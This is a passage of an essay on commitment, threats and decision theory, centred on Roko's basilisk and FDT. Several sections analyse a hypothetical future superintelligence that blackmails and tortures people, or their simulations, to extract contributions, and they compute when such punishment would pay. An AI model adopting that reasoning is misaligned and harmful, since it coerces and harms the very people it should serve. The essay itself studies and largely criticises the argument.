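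In one version, followers saw the leader's actual move. In the other two versions, each leader wrote a move on a sticker and hid it inside an envelope. The leader then drew one of 100 chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true move or the false one on the outside. They wrote the false move 1% of the time in one version and 10% in the other. The follower had to respond before opening the envelope. Huck and Müller later ran a ten-round session with 22 more students and a 10% error rate.

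| Error rate | Leaders | Pressed in first round | Pressed in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 20 | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 20 | 7 | 14 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 11 | 3 | 9 |

In Bagwell's equilibrium, no leader presses when the information is noisy. Most leaders in the 10% versions held back at first but moved towards pressing with practice. They were right to, because followers didn't ignore the envelopes. Followers stood firm only 16 of the 212 times (7.5%) they received an envelope indicating that the leader had pressed. When they could see the real move, they stood firm 10.4% of the time after the leader pressed. They seem to have treated a report that was usually right as if it were the move itself.

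Players also departed from the theory when there was no noise. Leaders held back in 23 of 100 decisions, although pressing would normally have earned them more. An earlier clash with a follower who stood firm could explain only three of those decisions. Huck and Müller suspected that the leaders were bored with such a simple game, or perhaps cared about fairness. Two followers gave up 1.60 marks to punish a leader for pressing, and one of them did so in every remaining round. A threatener would lose money on followers like these, even if they could see its commitment clearly.

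By the last round, the leaders' choices were statistically compatible with van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium. This is only weak evidence that the students had learned to play it, because there were few leaders and followers rarely received a report of a leader holding back, the case in which the equilibrium prediction is most distinctive. Huck and Müller give a simpler explanation, that followers believed the reports and leaders learned to take advantage of this. The published version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000) covers four versions of the game and again finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

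The leaders kept their advantage because the followers had good information, not because the followers knew that the leader had moved first. In *The quality of the signal matters*, Müller tested the second explanation in a follow-up and rejected it. If it had been right, a threatener could benefit from committing first even if its target could not see the commitment.

### Targets who see and targets who don't

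The students' trust in the envelopes was more reasonable than Bagwell's argument suggests. A follower should ignore a report only if she is already certain of the leader's move. Suppose she thinks there is a 2% chance that the leader has held back, perhaps because it is confused or has unusual preferences. If she then reads a report that it held back, and such reports are wrong 1% of the time, she should be about two-thirds sure that the report is true. She therefore stands firm, which gives the leader a reason to press after all.

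Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) argue in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* that a commitment loses its value in these models only if the follower is already sure what the leader has done and so has nothing to learn by looking. In real life, people are almost never that sure. This seems right, and it makes Bagwell's result a poor guide to ordinary threats.

They also consider a leader that doesn't know whether the follower can see its move. In their example, the leader gets 7 if it presses and the follower gives way. If the leader holds back, a follower who can see the move stands firm, and the leader gets 6. A follower who can't see it and expects the leader to press gives way by mistake, and the leader gets 10. Holding back is therefore better for the leader on average only if fewer than three quarters of followers can see the move. Otherwise there is an equilibrium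 in which the leader presses and every follower gives way, including those who can't see.

The corresponding figure for the threat is much lower. Suppose some targets can see perfectly whether the machine is there, others see nothing, and the threatener can't tell them apart. If the targets who see nothing expect a machine, they pay, so a threatener that installs one collects 99 from every target. Without the machine, it collects 100 from each target who can't see and nothing from the rest. Installing the machine is therefore at least as good if 1% or more of targets can see. If more than 10% can see, the machine is worth installing even if all the others refuse, because the payments from those who see it cover the losses.

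So being unable to see a threat doesn't always protect the target. Like the woman at sea without a radio, she is safe if the threatener knows she can't see. If the threatener treats her as one of many targets, she may face a real machine, because the others would have noticed if there were none. Her forecast doesn't depend on whether this threatener has a machine, but it may still be accurate, because other targets' forecasts do depend on this.

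A target might therefore want to make her blindness public. Poulsen and Roos (2010), in *Do people make strategic commitments?*, tested whether people would do something similar in a bargaining game. One player demanded a share of a sum of money, and then the other made her own demand. If the second player saw a greedy demand, the best she could do was take what was left. She could avoid this pressure by committing beforehand not to look. The players learned to do this, but it took them a long time.

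### When looking costs something

So far the target has received her information for free. In a 2004 paper, the economist Felix Várdy instead let the follower either pay a small amount to see the leader's move perfectly or see nothing.

Suppose the target has to spend 1 to find out for certain whether the machine is there. If she is already sure that it is, she won't spend anything to confirm it. She will just pay the threatener, which could therefore have skipped the machine and saved the installation cost. As in Bagwell's argument, the only equilibrium in pure strategies has no machine, and the target refuses without looking.

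The threat again works in a mixed equilibrium. The threatener installs the machine 99% of the time, and the target looks 1% of the time and otherwise pays without looking. If she looks, she spends 1 for a 1% chance of saving 100. If the threatener leaves out the machine, it saves 1 but has a 1% chance of losing a payment of 100. Neither can do better by changing its odds, and the threatener earns 99, as much as if she always looked. Várdy found the same pattern in his games, where commitment loses its value in pure strategies but regains it in mixed ones if looking costs little enough.

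In some games, no mixed equilibrium preserves the leader's advantage. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies contests, such as two pressure groups spending money to influence a law. It assumes that each group's prospects vary smoothly with its spending, so that a single amount is always best given what it expects of its rival. The leader would like to be unpredictable, because its rival would then have a reason to look at what it spent, but it will always choose the amount that is best for it. The rival can work out that amount without looking, so it won't pay even a tiny fee to look, and the leader gains nothing by moving first.

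Morgan and Várdy contrast this with tournaments, in which the follower can pay to see the result of the leader's effort. In a long jump, for example, the second competitor can find out how far the first one jumped. Luck affects the distance, so the second competitor would learn something from it even if they already knew exactly how hard the first had tried. If the cost of looking is low enough, the follower pays it, and the leader keeps its whole advantage.

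Morgan and Vardy (2013) extended the negative result to standard models of firms competing over quantities and prices. They also found that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational, for example if they sometimes choose a worse option by mistake. The result also depends on what information the follower can buy. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, let her choose how precise that information is, rather than only whether to buy it. If the leader is the favourite to win, there is then an equilibrium in which it chooses its effort at random and keeps the full value of commitment.

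### The cost of modelling a threatener

The target of an acausal threat is in a similar position to Várdy's follower. She can learn what the threatener will do only by working it out herself, and she has to decide whether that is worth the time and effort.

How much she should be willing to spend on studying the threatener depends on what she already believes. Suppose that enough study would tell her for certain whether the threatener would carry out the threat. If her forecast is 1%, she would refuse without the answer and lose 5 on average. With the answer, she would pay 100 only in the 1% of cases where the threat was real, and lose 1 on average, so the answer is worth 4 to her. If her forecast is 99%, she would pay without the answer, and the answer is worth 1, because it has only a 1% chance of saving her 100. The answer is worth most, 80, if her forecast is 20%, where paying and refusing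 have the same expected loss.

A target who is nearly sure either way therefore has little reason to study the threatener, unless studying it is very cheap. If she doesn't study it, her forecast won't depend on how this particular threatener makes decisions, and a policy of carrying out threats won't change what she does. A threatener that wants to gain by such a policy needs at least some targets who are unsure enough to investigate, and able to find the right answer. (A target may also want to stay ignorant so that threatening her is pointless.)

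A threatener would normally try to make its commitment easier to see. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions under which threats work, mentions partly carrying out a threat as a way to do this, but adds that it doesn't work if the threatener can act only in the distant future, long after the conflict is over.

The essay also describes an argument that when one side is much better at predicting the other, the worse predictor has the advantage. If only the threatener can predict the other side, the target can commit to refusing and be confident that the threatener will notice, while the threatener can't show the target a commitment of its own. If only the target can predict the other side, the threatener has the advantage.

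In all the games above, the leader moves first and its move affects what the follower sees. A target who pays to look for a machine learns what the threatener has already done, but one who models a future agent is estimating a choice the agent hasn't made yet. Her estimate is already fixed by the time the agent chooses.

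## Can a future agent gain by punishing people who predicted it?

A future agent can't change a prediction that somebody made before the agent existed, but Roko argued that it could still benefit from being the kind of agent whose predicted behavior frightens people. The LessWrong wiki explains how this might work with a story about two agents, Alice and Bob.

Alice lives before Bob. She knows his program exactly and is certain that he will one day exist. The program makes him do things she likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Bob can't send her a message, but she can tell from his program what will happen if she keeps her money, so she seems to have a good reason to leave it to him.

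Alice doesn't need an unusual decision theory to reach this conclusion. She acts before Bob, so keeping the money would cause the later harm, and even a follower of CDT would pay to avoid it. Bob does need such a theory, such as TDT, to have a reason to punish her. If he follows CDT, he treats Alice's choice as settled and won't waste anything on punishing it. Alice can see this in his program, so she keeps her money. A 2014 article in the magazine *Slate*, which LessWrong quotes, therefore seems mistaken in suggesting that the argument is a threat only to people who accept the theories behind it.

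### Why Bob might follow through

The case for a Bob who punishes relies on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the wiki's version, each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two followers of CDT end up with $1 each.

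Now suppose each player faces an exact copy of himself. The copies will make the same choice, so they will get either $10 each or $1 each. CDT still recommends defecting, because neither copy's choice causes the other's. Followers of TDT cooperate, because they think of themselves as deciding what both copies do. Followers of updateless decision theory (UDT), which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed after TDT, also cooperate.

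If Alice models Bob accurately, she has something like a copy of his program in her head. A Bob who follows TDT or UDT can therefore treat his decision about how to respond to a refusal as also determining what the copy does, and so what Alice expects. She will have foreseen whether he punishes refusals, so she will have kept her money if he doesn't and probably paid if he does.

The comparison is imperfect, though. Both prisoners do better if both cooperate, so each wants the other to be able to predict him. Alice would be better off if Bob couldn't threaten her, and she gains nothing by making his threat work. Even if a decision theory lets Bob carry out such a threat, it doesn't follow that Alice should give in.

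### From Bob to a superintelligence

In his July 2010 post, Roko put a future AI in Bob's position. He assumed that its makers would build it to follow coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's name for a hypothetical procedure that would pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress. Such an AI would want to protect people from existential risks, dangers that could destroy humanity, and it could start sooner if people helped create it sooner. Roko thought it would therefore want people to give as much money as possible to the cause.

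He also assumed that the AI would reason acausally, as Bob does, and that some people could predict its reasoning well enough for their choices to depend on its policy. The AI might then have committed itself to punishing everyone who had known about existential risks and given less than all of their disposable income. Roko admitted that this would be unjust, but called the injustice "oh-so-very utilitarian".

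Roko expected the AI to single out people who had thought about this argument, because they had a better chance of mentally simulating its program. According to Felton (2025), in *Roko's Basilisk*, they might also face worse punishments than people who had known nothing about it. Many of them could be dead by the time the AI existed. The philosopher Isabel Millar, quoted by Felton, describes the AI as simulating the dead person and torturing the simulation. The threat would then work only on someone who cared what happened to her simulation, or who thought that the simulation would be her.

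*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* explains that Roko concluded nobody should build this kind of AI, not that people should pay. A commenter called Gerard objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, rather than raise money for it. Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. He wanted researchers to replace CEV with a goal that would not let an AI use punishment to motivate people who were trying to reduce existential risks.

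Alice's position also differs from that of Roko's readers because she is certain that Bob will exist. Suppose the target in the running example is sure that the threatener would punish her if it existed, but thinks it has only a one-in-ten chance of ever existing. She would lose 50 on average by refusing and 100 by complying, so she refuses. Roko later put the probability involved at something like 1 in 500. At those odds, a target would give in only if the punishment were more than 500 times as bad as complying, which may be why the story involves torture rather than a milder punishment.

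### Yudkowsky's reply

In an angry 2010 comment, Yudkowsky told Roko not to think "in sufficient detail" about superintelligences that might be considering blackmailing him. He claimed that only this kind of thinking could give them a motive to follow through on the blackmail. He also doubted that anyone foolish enough to try thinking this way knew the necessary details, and he wasn't sure he knew them himself.

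Yudkowsky therefore accepted that a prediction could in principle give a later agent a motive. He thought the obvious response was to accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. He also suggested that a friendly AI could cancel the effects of anything people had done because of genuine blackmail. A threatener that expected this would gain nothing from a target who gave in.

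He was surely right that an agent gains nothing by threatening people who have never thought about it. But it doesn't follow that thinking about the agent in detail is enough to give it a motive. We can see what else is needed by working out how much the threatener in the running example gains from a policy of carrying out its threats.

### What the policy is worth

Let *q*₁ be the chance that the target complies if the threatener's policy is to carry out the threat. Let *q*₀ be the chance that she complies if its policy is to spare her. A threatener that carries out its threats gets 100 with probability *q*₁ and loses 10 with probability 1 − *q*₁. One that spares everybody gets 100 with probability *q*₀ and otherwise gets nothing. The gain from the policy is the difference between the two:

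gain = (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × 100 − (1 − *q*₁) × 10

The first part is the extra money the policy brings in, and the second is the average cost of punishing targets who refuse anyway. The table applies the formula to four kinds of target, with probabilities invented for illustration.

| Target | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Threatener's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never thought about the threatener | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Is afraid, whatever the policy really is | 0.8 | 0.8 | −2 |
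| Makes a forecast that tracks the policy, and often gives in | 0.6 | 0.1 | +46 |
| Predicts the policy perfectly, and always refuses | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The unaware target refuses because she doesn't know anyone wants anything from her, and punishing her wastes 10. The frightened target's forecast doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so the agent gains nothing from her fear by adopting the policy, and it loses 10 in the one case in five where she refuses.

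The threatener gains from a policy of punishing refusal only against the target whose forecast tracks the policy and who often gives in. The policy raises the chance that she complies by 50 percentage points, which adds 50 to the threatener's expected payoff, and punishing her when she refuses lowers it by 4 on average. The target who always refuses may understand the threatener even better, but the threatener gains no more from punishing her than from punishing someone who has never heard of it.

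Predicting a future agent's threat gives the agent a reason to carry it out only if the prediction depends on what the agent would actually do and the person threatened acts on that prediction. Someone could worry about a future AI every day for years without meeting either condition.

If the target would never pay a threatener that spared her, *q*₀ is zero and the policy breaks even when *q*₁ is 10/110, or about 9%. Whatever *q*₀ is, the threatener gains if the policy persuades more than one in eleven of the targets who would otherwise have refused to pay. The threshold is low because the threatener loses much less by punishing than it gains from a payment. The threat Gauthier described in 1984 needed the same odds of success, but his threatener spoke to its target before she chose.

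The gain can also fall below −10 if the policy puts people off, which was the point of Gerard's remark about the mob. Suppose 10% of people would willingly help a harmless AI, but only 5% would help one that tortured those who didn't. The AI would then lose 5 in contributions and 9.5 in carrying out punishments, for a gain of −14.5.

### Choosing whom to punish

The formula also shows why Roko expected the AI to single out people who knew his argument. Suppose one person in 100 makes a forecast that tracks the AI's policy and often gives in, while the other 99 have never heard of the argument. The AI loses more than 9 per person on average if it punishes everyone who fails to contribute, but if it punishes only those who knew the argument, it gains 46 from each of them and loses nothing on the rest.

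But many people who know the argument probably have fears that have little to do with what the AI would really do. The AI would lose 2 on each of them and gain 46 on each person whose forecast tracked its policy. If it couldn't tell the two groups apart, it would gain overall by punishing both as long as more than one person in 24 made a forecast that tracked its policy. A badly informed target could therefore be punished because the AI couldn't tell her from better-informed ones, much as a target who can't see the threatener's machine may face a real one because other targets can see it.

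A powerful AI might be able to tell from the records people left whether their forecasts depended on its actual policy. It could then spare the frightened people whose forecasts didn't, since they would have behaved the same way whatever it planned to do with them.

### A threatener that means well

The threatener in the running example doesn't care about the target's losses, but Roko's AI is supposed to be benevolent. Suppose the AI counts the target's losses as its own. If she pays, her loss of 100 cancels its gain of 100. If it punishes her, it loses 510 instead of 10, so no forecast could make the policy worthwhile.

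Roko was thinking of payments that would help save humanity, so they might do far more good than they cost the people who made them. If each payment is worth 10,000, compliance does 9,900 of good on balance. If nobody would pay without the threat, the policy does more good than harm whenever *q*₁ is above about 5%. An AI that simply added up gains and losses could therefore be benevolent and still find the threat worthwhile.

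However, the figure rises steeply with the size of the harm. If the harm is 100,000 instead of 500, *q*₁ has to be above 91%. This is a problem for Roko's argument, because people who think the AI is unlikely to exist or to punish them will give in only if the threatened harm is very large, and those are the threats a benevolent agent has the most reason not to carry out.

Yudkowsky's simpler objection was that an AI pursuing CEV would never use torture or blackmail, because they are contrary to ordinary human values. He regarded this part of Roko's argument as a distraction, since other agents might have fewer scruples.

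### After the refusal

The gain of 46 is an average over the cases where the target pays and those where she refuses. Once she has refused, decision theories disagree about whether the threatener should punish her. Yudkowsky and Soares give formulas for what CDT, EDT and FDT recommend. Their blackmail examples all cover how a target should respond, but the same formulas apply to a threatener.

All three theories tell an agent to imagine taking each available act, estimate how well things would go, and choose the best act. They differ over what else the agent should imagine changing along with the act. The results below are for a threatener whose target has refused, assuming that targets like her have a 60% chance of paying an agent that punishes and a 10% chance of paying one that doesn't.

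| Theory | Value of carrying out | Value of sparing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | −10 | 0 | Spare |
| EDT | −10 | 0 | Spare |
| FDT | +56 | +10 | Carry out |

A follower of CDT treats the refusal as settled, as Bob would if he followed CDT, and keeps its 10 by not punishing the target. A follower of EDT also keeps its 10, but for a different reason. Carrying out the threat would ordinarily be evidence that the target had foreseen it and paid, but the threatener already knows that she refused, so it would learn from punishing her only that it had lost 10.

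EDT gives a different answer if the target has made her choice but the threatener hasn't yet learned it. Suppose the threatener can set up a machine that will punish her if she refused. Setting it up would be evidence that she paid, because 60% of targets pay a threatener that punishes and only 10% pay one that doesn't. A follower of EDT would therefore set up the machine, while a follower of CDT wouldn't, because it has nothing to gain by then and might lose 10. Yudkowsky and Soares criticize EDT for a similar oddity. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold, because they would take both boxes if they saw the million, and the predictor would have foreseen this and left the million out.

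EDT can also go wrong about which correlations matter. If frightened societies tend to build vindictive AIs, and frightened people tend to pay, then vindictive AIs would receive more payments than merciful ones even if nobody's forecast tracked any AI's policy. But an AI would not gain any payments by being vindictive. This is the smoking lesion problem again, with fear as the lesion. The gain formula works only if *q*₁ and *q*₀ describe what the same target would do under each policy, not how often people pay each kind of AI.

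### The formula for FDT

FDT recommends the act that the following formula selects:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximizes E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

Here *x* is what the agent has observed, in this case the refusal. *P* is its set of probabilities, and *G* is a graph of what depends on what. *V* is the value of the outcome to the agent, and E(*V* | …) is the value it expects given the condition after the bar. The term "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation and means setting one variable directly, updating everything that depends on it, and leaving the rest unchanged.

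The formula for CDT also contains a "do", but there the agent sets its own physical act. In the FDT formula, the agent sets the output of its decision procedure, which is why FDT appears on both sides. The copy inside the brackets is a variable in the agent's model of the world. It stands for whatever the procedure will recommend, and the agent can include it without already knowing what that will be.

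FDT also treats observations differently. A threatener that follows FDT uses the refusal to identify which output it is choosing, namely its procedure's response to a refusal, but it doesn't hold the refusal fixed when comparing its options. The target based her forecast on that output. When the threatener imagines the output being "carry out", it imagines a 60% chance that she paid, for an average payoff of 56. When it imagines "spare", the chance is 10% and the average payoff is 10. So it carries out the threat, even though it knows that this target kept her money.

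A follower of FDT would spare the other three kinds of target. For example, a threatener that spares the frightened target gets 80 on average from her, while one that punishes her gets 78. FDT doesn't make an agent vengeful in general, just as it doesn't make an agent take one box when the predictor has filled the boxes without considering what the agent would do.

As far as Yudkowsky and Soares could tell, the form of FDT that ranks whole policies differs from this one only when several agents are involved. Both give the same result here, because the best policy against the target who often gives in is to punish refusals and spare everyone who pays. An updateless agent follows that policy too.

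### Is it reasonable to punish her?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this way of choosing with a story from Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 and hand it over when they arrive. The driver can't enforce the bargain, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Followers of CDT and EDT know that they wouldn't pay once they were safe, so they can't honestly promise to, and the driver leaves them to die. A follower of FDT would pay, so the driver takes her to the city.

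Followers of CDT and EDT would gladly bind themselves to pay if they had a way to do so beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to do something, it is also rational to act predictably as though you had. A threatener that didn't exist when its target chose had no chance to use Schelling's devices, but if this argument is right, the threatener doesn't need them.

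On Gauthier's revised view, the passenger should pay but the threatener should not punish, because only the passenger has gained anything. FDT does not make this distinction. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an agent following FDT can do badly in the situation it observes, provided that the same choice does better on average over all the situations it might have met.

A proponent of CDT will object that the threatener is ignoring its knowledge that this target didn't pay. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the same objection in Newcomb's problem that it assumes the other party's choice is fixed, which is the point in dispute. If the target's forecast depends on the threatener's procedure, then an agent that imagines a different output but the same forecast is imagining a forecast that fails to track the procedure, like a calculator that gets its sum wrong.

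This reply relies on the 60% chance of payment before the target refused, so it works better for a threatener that existed then and could have made that estimate itself. A threatener that has always known about the refusal would have to use the odds of a situation it was never in, and it isn't obvious which odds those should be. UDT starts from probabilities that ignore what the agent has since observed. A critic could say that the threatener should start from what it knows, in which case both *q*₁ and *q*₀ are zero for this target and punishing her is a pure loss.

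### The missing theory

FDT also has a technical gap. Its formula needs a graph that shows how everything else would change if the agent's procedure had a different output. Pearl worked out how to find the causal part of such a graph by observation and experiment, but when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2017, nobody had done the same for the other kinds of dependence that FDT relies on. They called this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

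A fixed procedure with a fixed input can have only one output. If Bob's program punishes Alice, asking what would have happened if the same program had spared her is like asking what would have happened if 6288 + 1048 had not been 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people reason this way fairly well in practice. Mathematicians can discuss what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, even though one of the two possibilities must be a contradiction. But there was no general method for working out how much of Alice's behaviour depended on Bob's output.

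The difficulty matters less when Alice has Bob's exact program, because she would run it and get whatever answer it gives. It matters much more for someone who has only read about superintelligence on the internet. She may reason that an AI which follows FDT would find threats useful, and so would probably punish her. Would she have reasoned differently if the real AI's procedure had recommended mercy? The gap between 0.6 and 0.1 in the example assumes an answer to this kind of question, and without a theory of the dependence we have no agreed way to find one. (In 2014 Yudkowsky doubted that anyone on Earth knew enough to make such a threat work on them, even on purpose.)

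### A threatener that might be a simulation

A follower of CDT might still carry out a failed threat if it isn't sure whether it is in a simulation. Suppose the target forecasts what the threatener will do by running a detailed simulation of it and showing the simulation a refusal. To the simulated threatener, this could look just like a real refusal. If the threatener is simulated, the target hasn't chosen yet, and what the threatener does now will cause her to give in or refuse.

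Suppose the threatener thinks it is in the simulation with probability *s*, and that the target will pay if and only if she sees it carry out the threat. Carrying out the threat gains 100 with probability *s* and loses 10 with probability 1 − *s*, so it is worth doing if *s* is above 1/11, the same break-even point as before. But here the reason is an ordinary causal one, so the threatener needs no special decision theory.

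A simulated threatener must want the real one to be paid, rather than wanting money only for itself. The target must also have run a simulation so detailed that the threatener can't tell it from reality. Alice might manage this if Bob is simple enough and her computer is fast enough, but worrying about a superintelligence doesn't simulate it in that much detail.

In the forum discussion *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, the threatener fears being punished itself. One participant argued that an agent would have a causal reason to punish people if it thought it was in a simulation and would suffer for sparing them. If the penalty for mercy were a loss of 500, the agent would give up 10 to punish the target as long as it thought the chance of being penalized was above 2%. Like Schelling's deposit, the feared penalty gives the threatener a reason to carry out the threat. But the penalty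 does not depend on whether the target predicted anything, so it could equally lead the threatener to punish people who had never heard of it.

The opening post of the same discussion argues that such simulations might be likely. It assumes that only one person in 10,000 would ever think about this question in the ordinary world, whereas nearly everyone would in a universe that punishing agents had filled with simulated people. Finding yourself thinking about it would then favour the simulated universe by 10,000 to one, so someone who had given it a one-in-a-million chance should raise that to about 1%. The poster later doubted this reasoning because exactly one observer is you on either hypothesis. The argument would also support any theory on which the universe is full of people thinking your present thoughts.

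Another participant pointed out that the simulator needs a reason to punish a merciful threatener, just as the threatener needs a reason to punish its target. If the simulator also fears being in a simulation, there has to be another simulator above it, and so on up a chain that might be very long. The last agent in the chain has nobody to fear, so it would save its resources. If all the agents can work this out, the fear disappears from the whole chain, as the threat of a price war does in Selten's 20 towns.

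The threatener would also have to know what the simulator wanted. One participant mentioned a proposal by Rolf Nelson that people could commit to creating AIs that would run such simulations and punish any simulated AI that tortured people. A threatener that took the possibility of simulation seriously would have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations.

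## What happens when each agent's choice depends on predicting the other's?

To work out what a policy of punishing refusals is worth, the threatener has to know, for each policy it might adopt, how likely the target is to pay. That likelihood depends on which policy the target predicts the threatener will adopt, so the threatener's choice depends on a prediction of that same choice.

A later threatener avoids part of this circularity because it can look up what the target did. But it still has to work out what she would have done if its policy had been different, and that depends on how she made her prediction.

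### Two forecasts that come true

In the running example, the target complies if her forecast is above 20%. If she tries to forecast as accurately as she can, what should she predict?

If a threatener follows CDT, it treats the target's forecast as fixed. If she forecasts a 10% chance that it will carry out the threat, she refuses, and the threatener spares her to keep its 10, so her forecast was too high. If she forecasts 90%, she pays. The threatener would have spared her if she had refused, so this forecast was also too high, but she could go on paying for years without finding out. Only a forecast of zero matches what the threatener would do, and a target who makes that forecast refuses safely.

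Now take a threatener that expects her forecast to move with its policy. If it adopts a policy of carrying out the threat with probability *p*, she will forecast *p*. Its expected payoff is then

−10*p* if *p* is 0.2 or less, and 100 if *p* is more than 0.2.

Any policy above 20% earns the threatener the full 100, because she pays and it never has to carry out the threat. If she might sometimes refuse by mistake, a lower probability saves it money, so it picks one just above 20%. If it picks 21%, she again forecasts correctly, expects to lose 105 by refusing, and pays.

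So a forecast of zero and a forecast of 21% can both be right with exactly the same payoffs, depending only on whether the threatener thinks its policy affects what the target predicts. The target can reason the same way. If she expects the threatener's policy to change with hers, she can adopt a policy of never paying, and the threatener does best to drop its threat.

### Programs that run each other

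The most direct way to predict a program is to run it. This works well if only one agent does it. In the table below, each agent either acts in a fixed way or simulates the other before choosing. The threatener's payoff is listed first.

| | Target always refuses | Target simulates the threatener, and pays if it would carry out the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener always carries out the threat | −10, −500 | 100, −100 |
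| Threatener simulates the target, and keeps to its threat only if she pays | 0, 0 | No result |

Two fixed programs produce the worst outcome because neither adjusts to the other. When a fixed program meets one that simulates it, the fixed program gets the outcome it wants. A target who simulates a fixed threatener finds that refusing would bring the harm, so she pays. A threatener that simulates a fixed target finds that she won't pay, so it gives up.

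If the target and the threatener each predict the other by simulating it, neither program ever halts. The target's program runs the threatener's, which runs the target's, and so on. A faster computer would only get through more levels. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who pointed out that a universal computer can predict other machines from their designs, but can't do so perfectly while also playing against them.

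A cleverer target might recognize the simulating threatener's code and refuse without running it. The threatener's simulation of her would then finish with a refusal, and the threatener would drop the threat. But a cleverer threatener could also recognize the simulating target's code and keep to its threat without running anything. The programs' logic stays the same if we swap the two roles, so we can't determine from logic alone which of them should give way.

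### Programs that read each other

A program can also treat another program as text, which it can always finish reading. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing what to do. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who studies these games, told Filan (2026) in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the idea dates to about 1984 and that researchers have since reinvented it about three times.

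The early papers all found the same program for the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used earlier, two players who submit it get $10 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most $1. A pair of programs like this, where neither player would gain by submitting a different one, is called a program equilibrium.

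*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) extended the trick to other games. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the other player can hold her to if she responds as well as she can. Tennenholtz proved that some program equilibrium produces any outcome that gives each player at least her threat point, as long as the players could also produce that outcome by choosing their moves separately, at random if they like. In this equilibrium, both players submit a program that plays its part in the outcome if the two texts match, and otherwise holds the other player to her threat point.

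In the running example, the threatener's threat point is 0, because it can do no better than walk away from a target who always refuses. The target's is −100, because she can do no better than pay a threatener that always carries out its threat. The theorem therefore rules out a refusal that is certain to bring harm, since the threatener would get −10, which is below its threat point. But it allows both of the other outcomes, "threaten and comply", where the threatener gets 100 and the target gets −100, and "refuse and never threaten", where both get 0.

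It also allows everything in between. Both could submit a program under which the target pays half the time and refuses unpunished the other half, for average payoffs of 50 to the threatener and −50 to her. Neither would gain by switching to a different program. If she switched, the threatener's copy would punish any refusal, leaving her with −100 at best, and if the threatener switched, her copy would refuse to pay, leaving it with 0 at best. In another equilibrium, she pays half the time and suffers the harm after one refusal in five, losing 100 on average, which is no more than she would lose by always paying.

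In the two simplest cases, the agents don't need to read each other's code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if two moves form a Nash equilibrium of the original game, then two programs that always make those moves form a program equilibrium. In the running example, "always carry out" and "always pay" are one such pair, and "always spare" and "always refuse" are another. Letting the agents see each other's code adds equilibria without removing these.

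Submitting a program is a commitment, since nobody can change it after a refusal. Program games therefore don't explain why an agent that is free to reconsider would carry out a failed threat. They are a better model of someone in Alice's position, who can read Bob's program long before it runs.

Programs that compare texts are also easy to upset. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that an extra space in one copy would be enough to make two such programs defect against each other. He also recalled an early tournament in which many entrants checked their opponent's code for certain words. The winning program, as he remembered it, contained the right words and defected anyway. A target who judged threateners like this would pay any that merely looked ruthless. (Language models now play such games as well. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had them submit Python programs, and found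 that they wrote code to parse their opponents' programs and adapt to them.)

### Simulations that stop at random

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a way to let programs simulate each other without running forever. In the prisoner's dilemma, his program cooperates with a small probability ε without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

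When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain has a chance ε of stopping at every level. The last program cooperates, and each program above it copies the one below. If ε is 5%, the average chain contains 20 runs, and fewer than one chain in 100 contains more than 100. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* still objects that the program can take a long time to run.

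Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Each level of simulation acts as one round of an imaginary repeated game. The method treats two differently written programs alike if they behave alike, which a text comparison does not.

We can apply the same solution to the two simulating programs in the running example. At each level of simulation, each program has a 5% chance of stopping and taking a default action. The results depend heavily on the default actions.

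| Threatener's default | Target's default | Target pays | Threatener harms her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out | Pay | Always | Never |
| Spare | Refuse | Never | Never |
| Carry out | Refuse | 49% of the time | 26% of the time |

If the defaults agree about who should give way, the answer passes unchanged up the chain. But if each program defaults to the outcome its own side prefers, the result depends on which program happens to stop the chain. Because the two agents run separate simulations, in about a quarter of cases each concludes that the other is about to give way, so the target refuses and suffers the harm.

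All these programs halt, but none of the three pairs in the table is an equilibrium. In the pair where the target always pays, she could switch to a program that always refuses. The threatener would see this in its simulation and carry out the threat only in the 5% of cases where it stopped at once, so she would lose 25 on average instead of 100. In the pair where she never pays, the threatener could switch to always carrying out the threat. She would see this 95% of the time and pay, so the threatener would gain 94.5 on average instead of nothing. In the pair where the defaults clash, she loses about 180 on average, so she would do better to pay.

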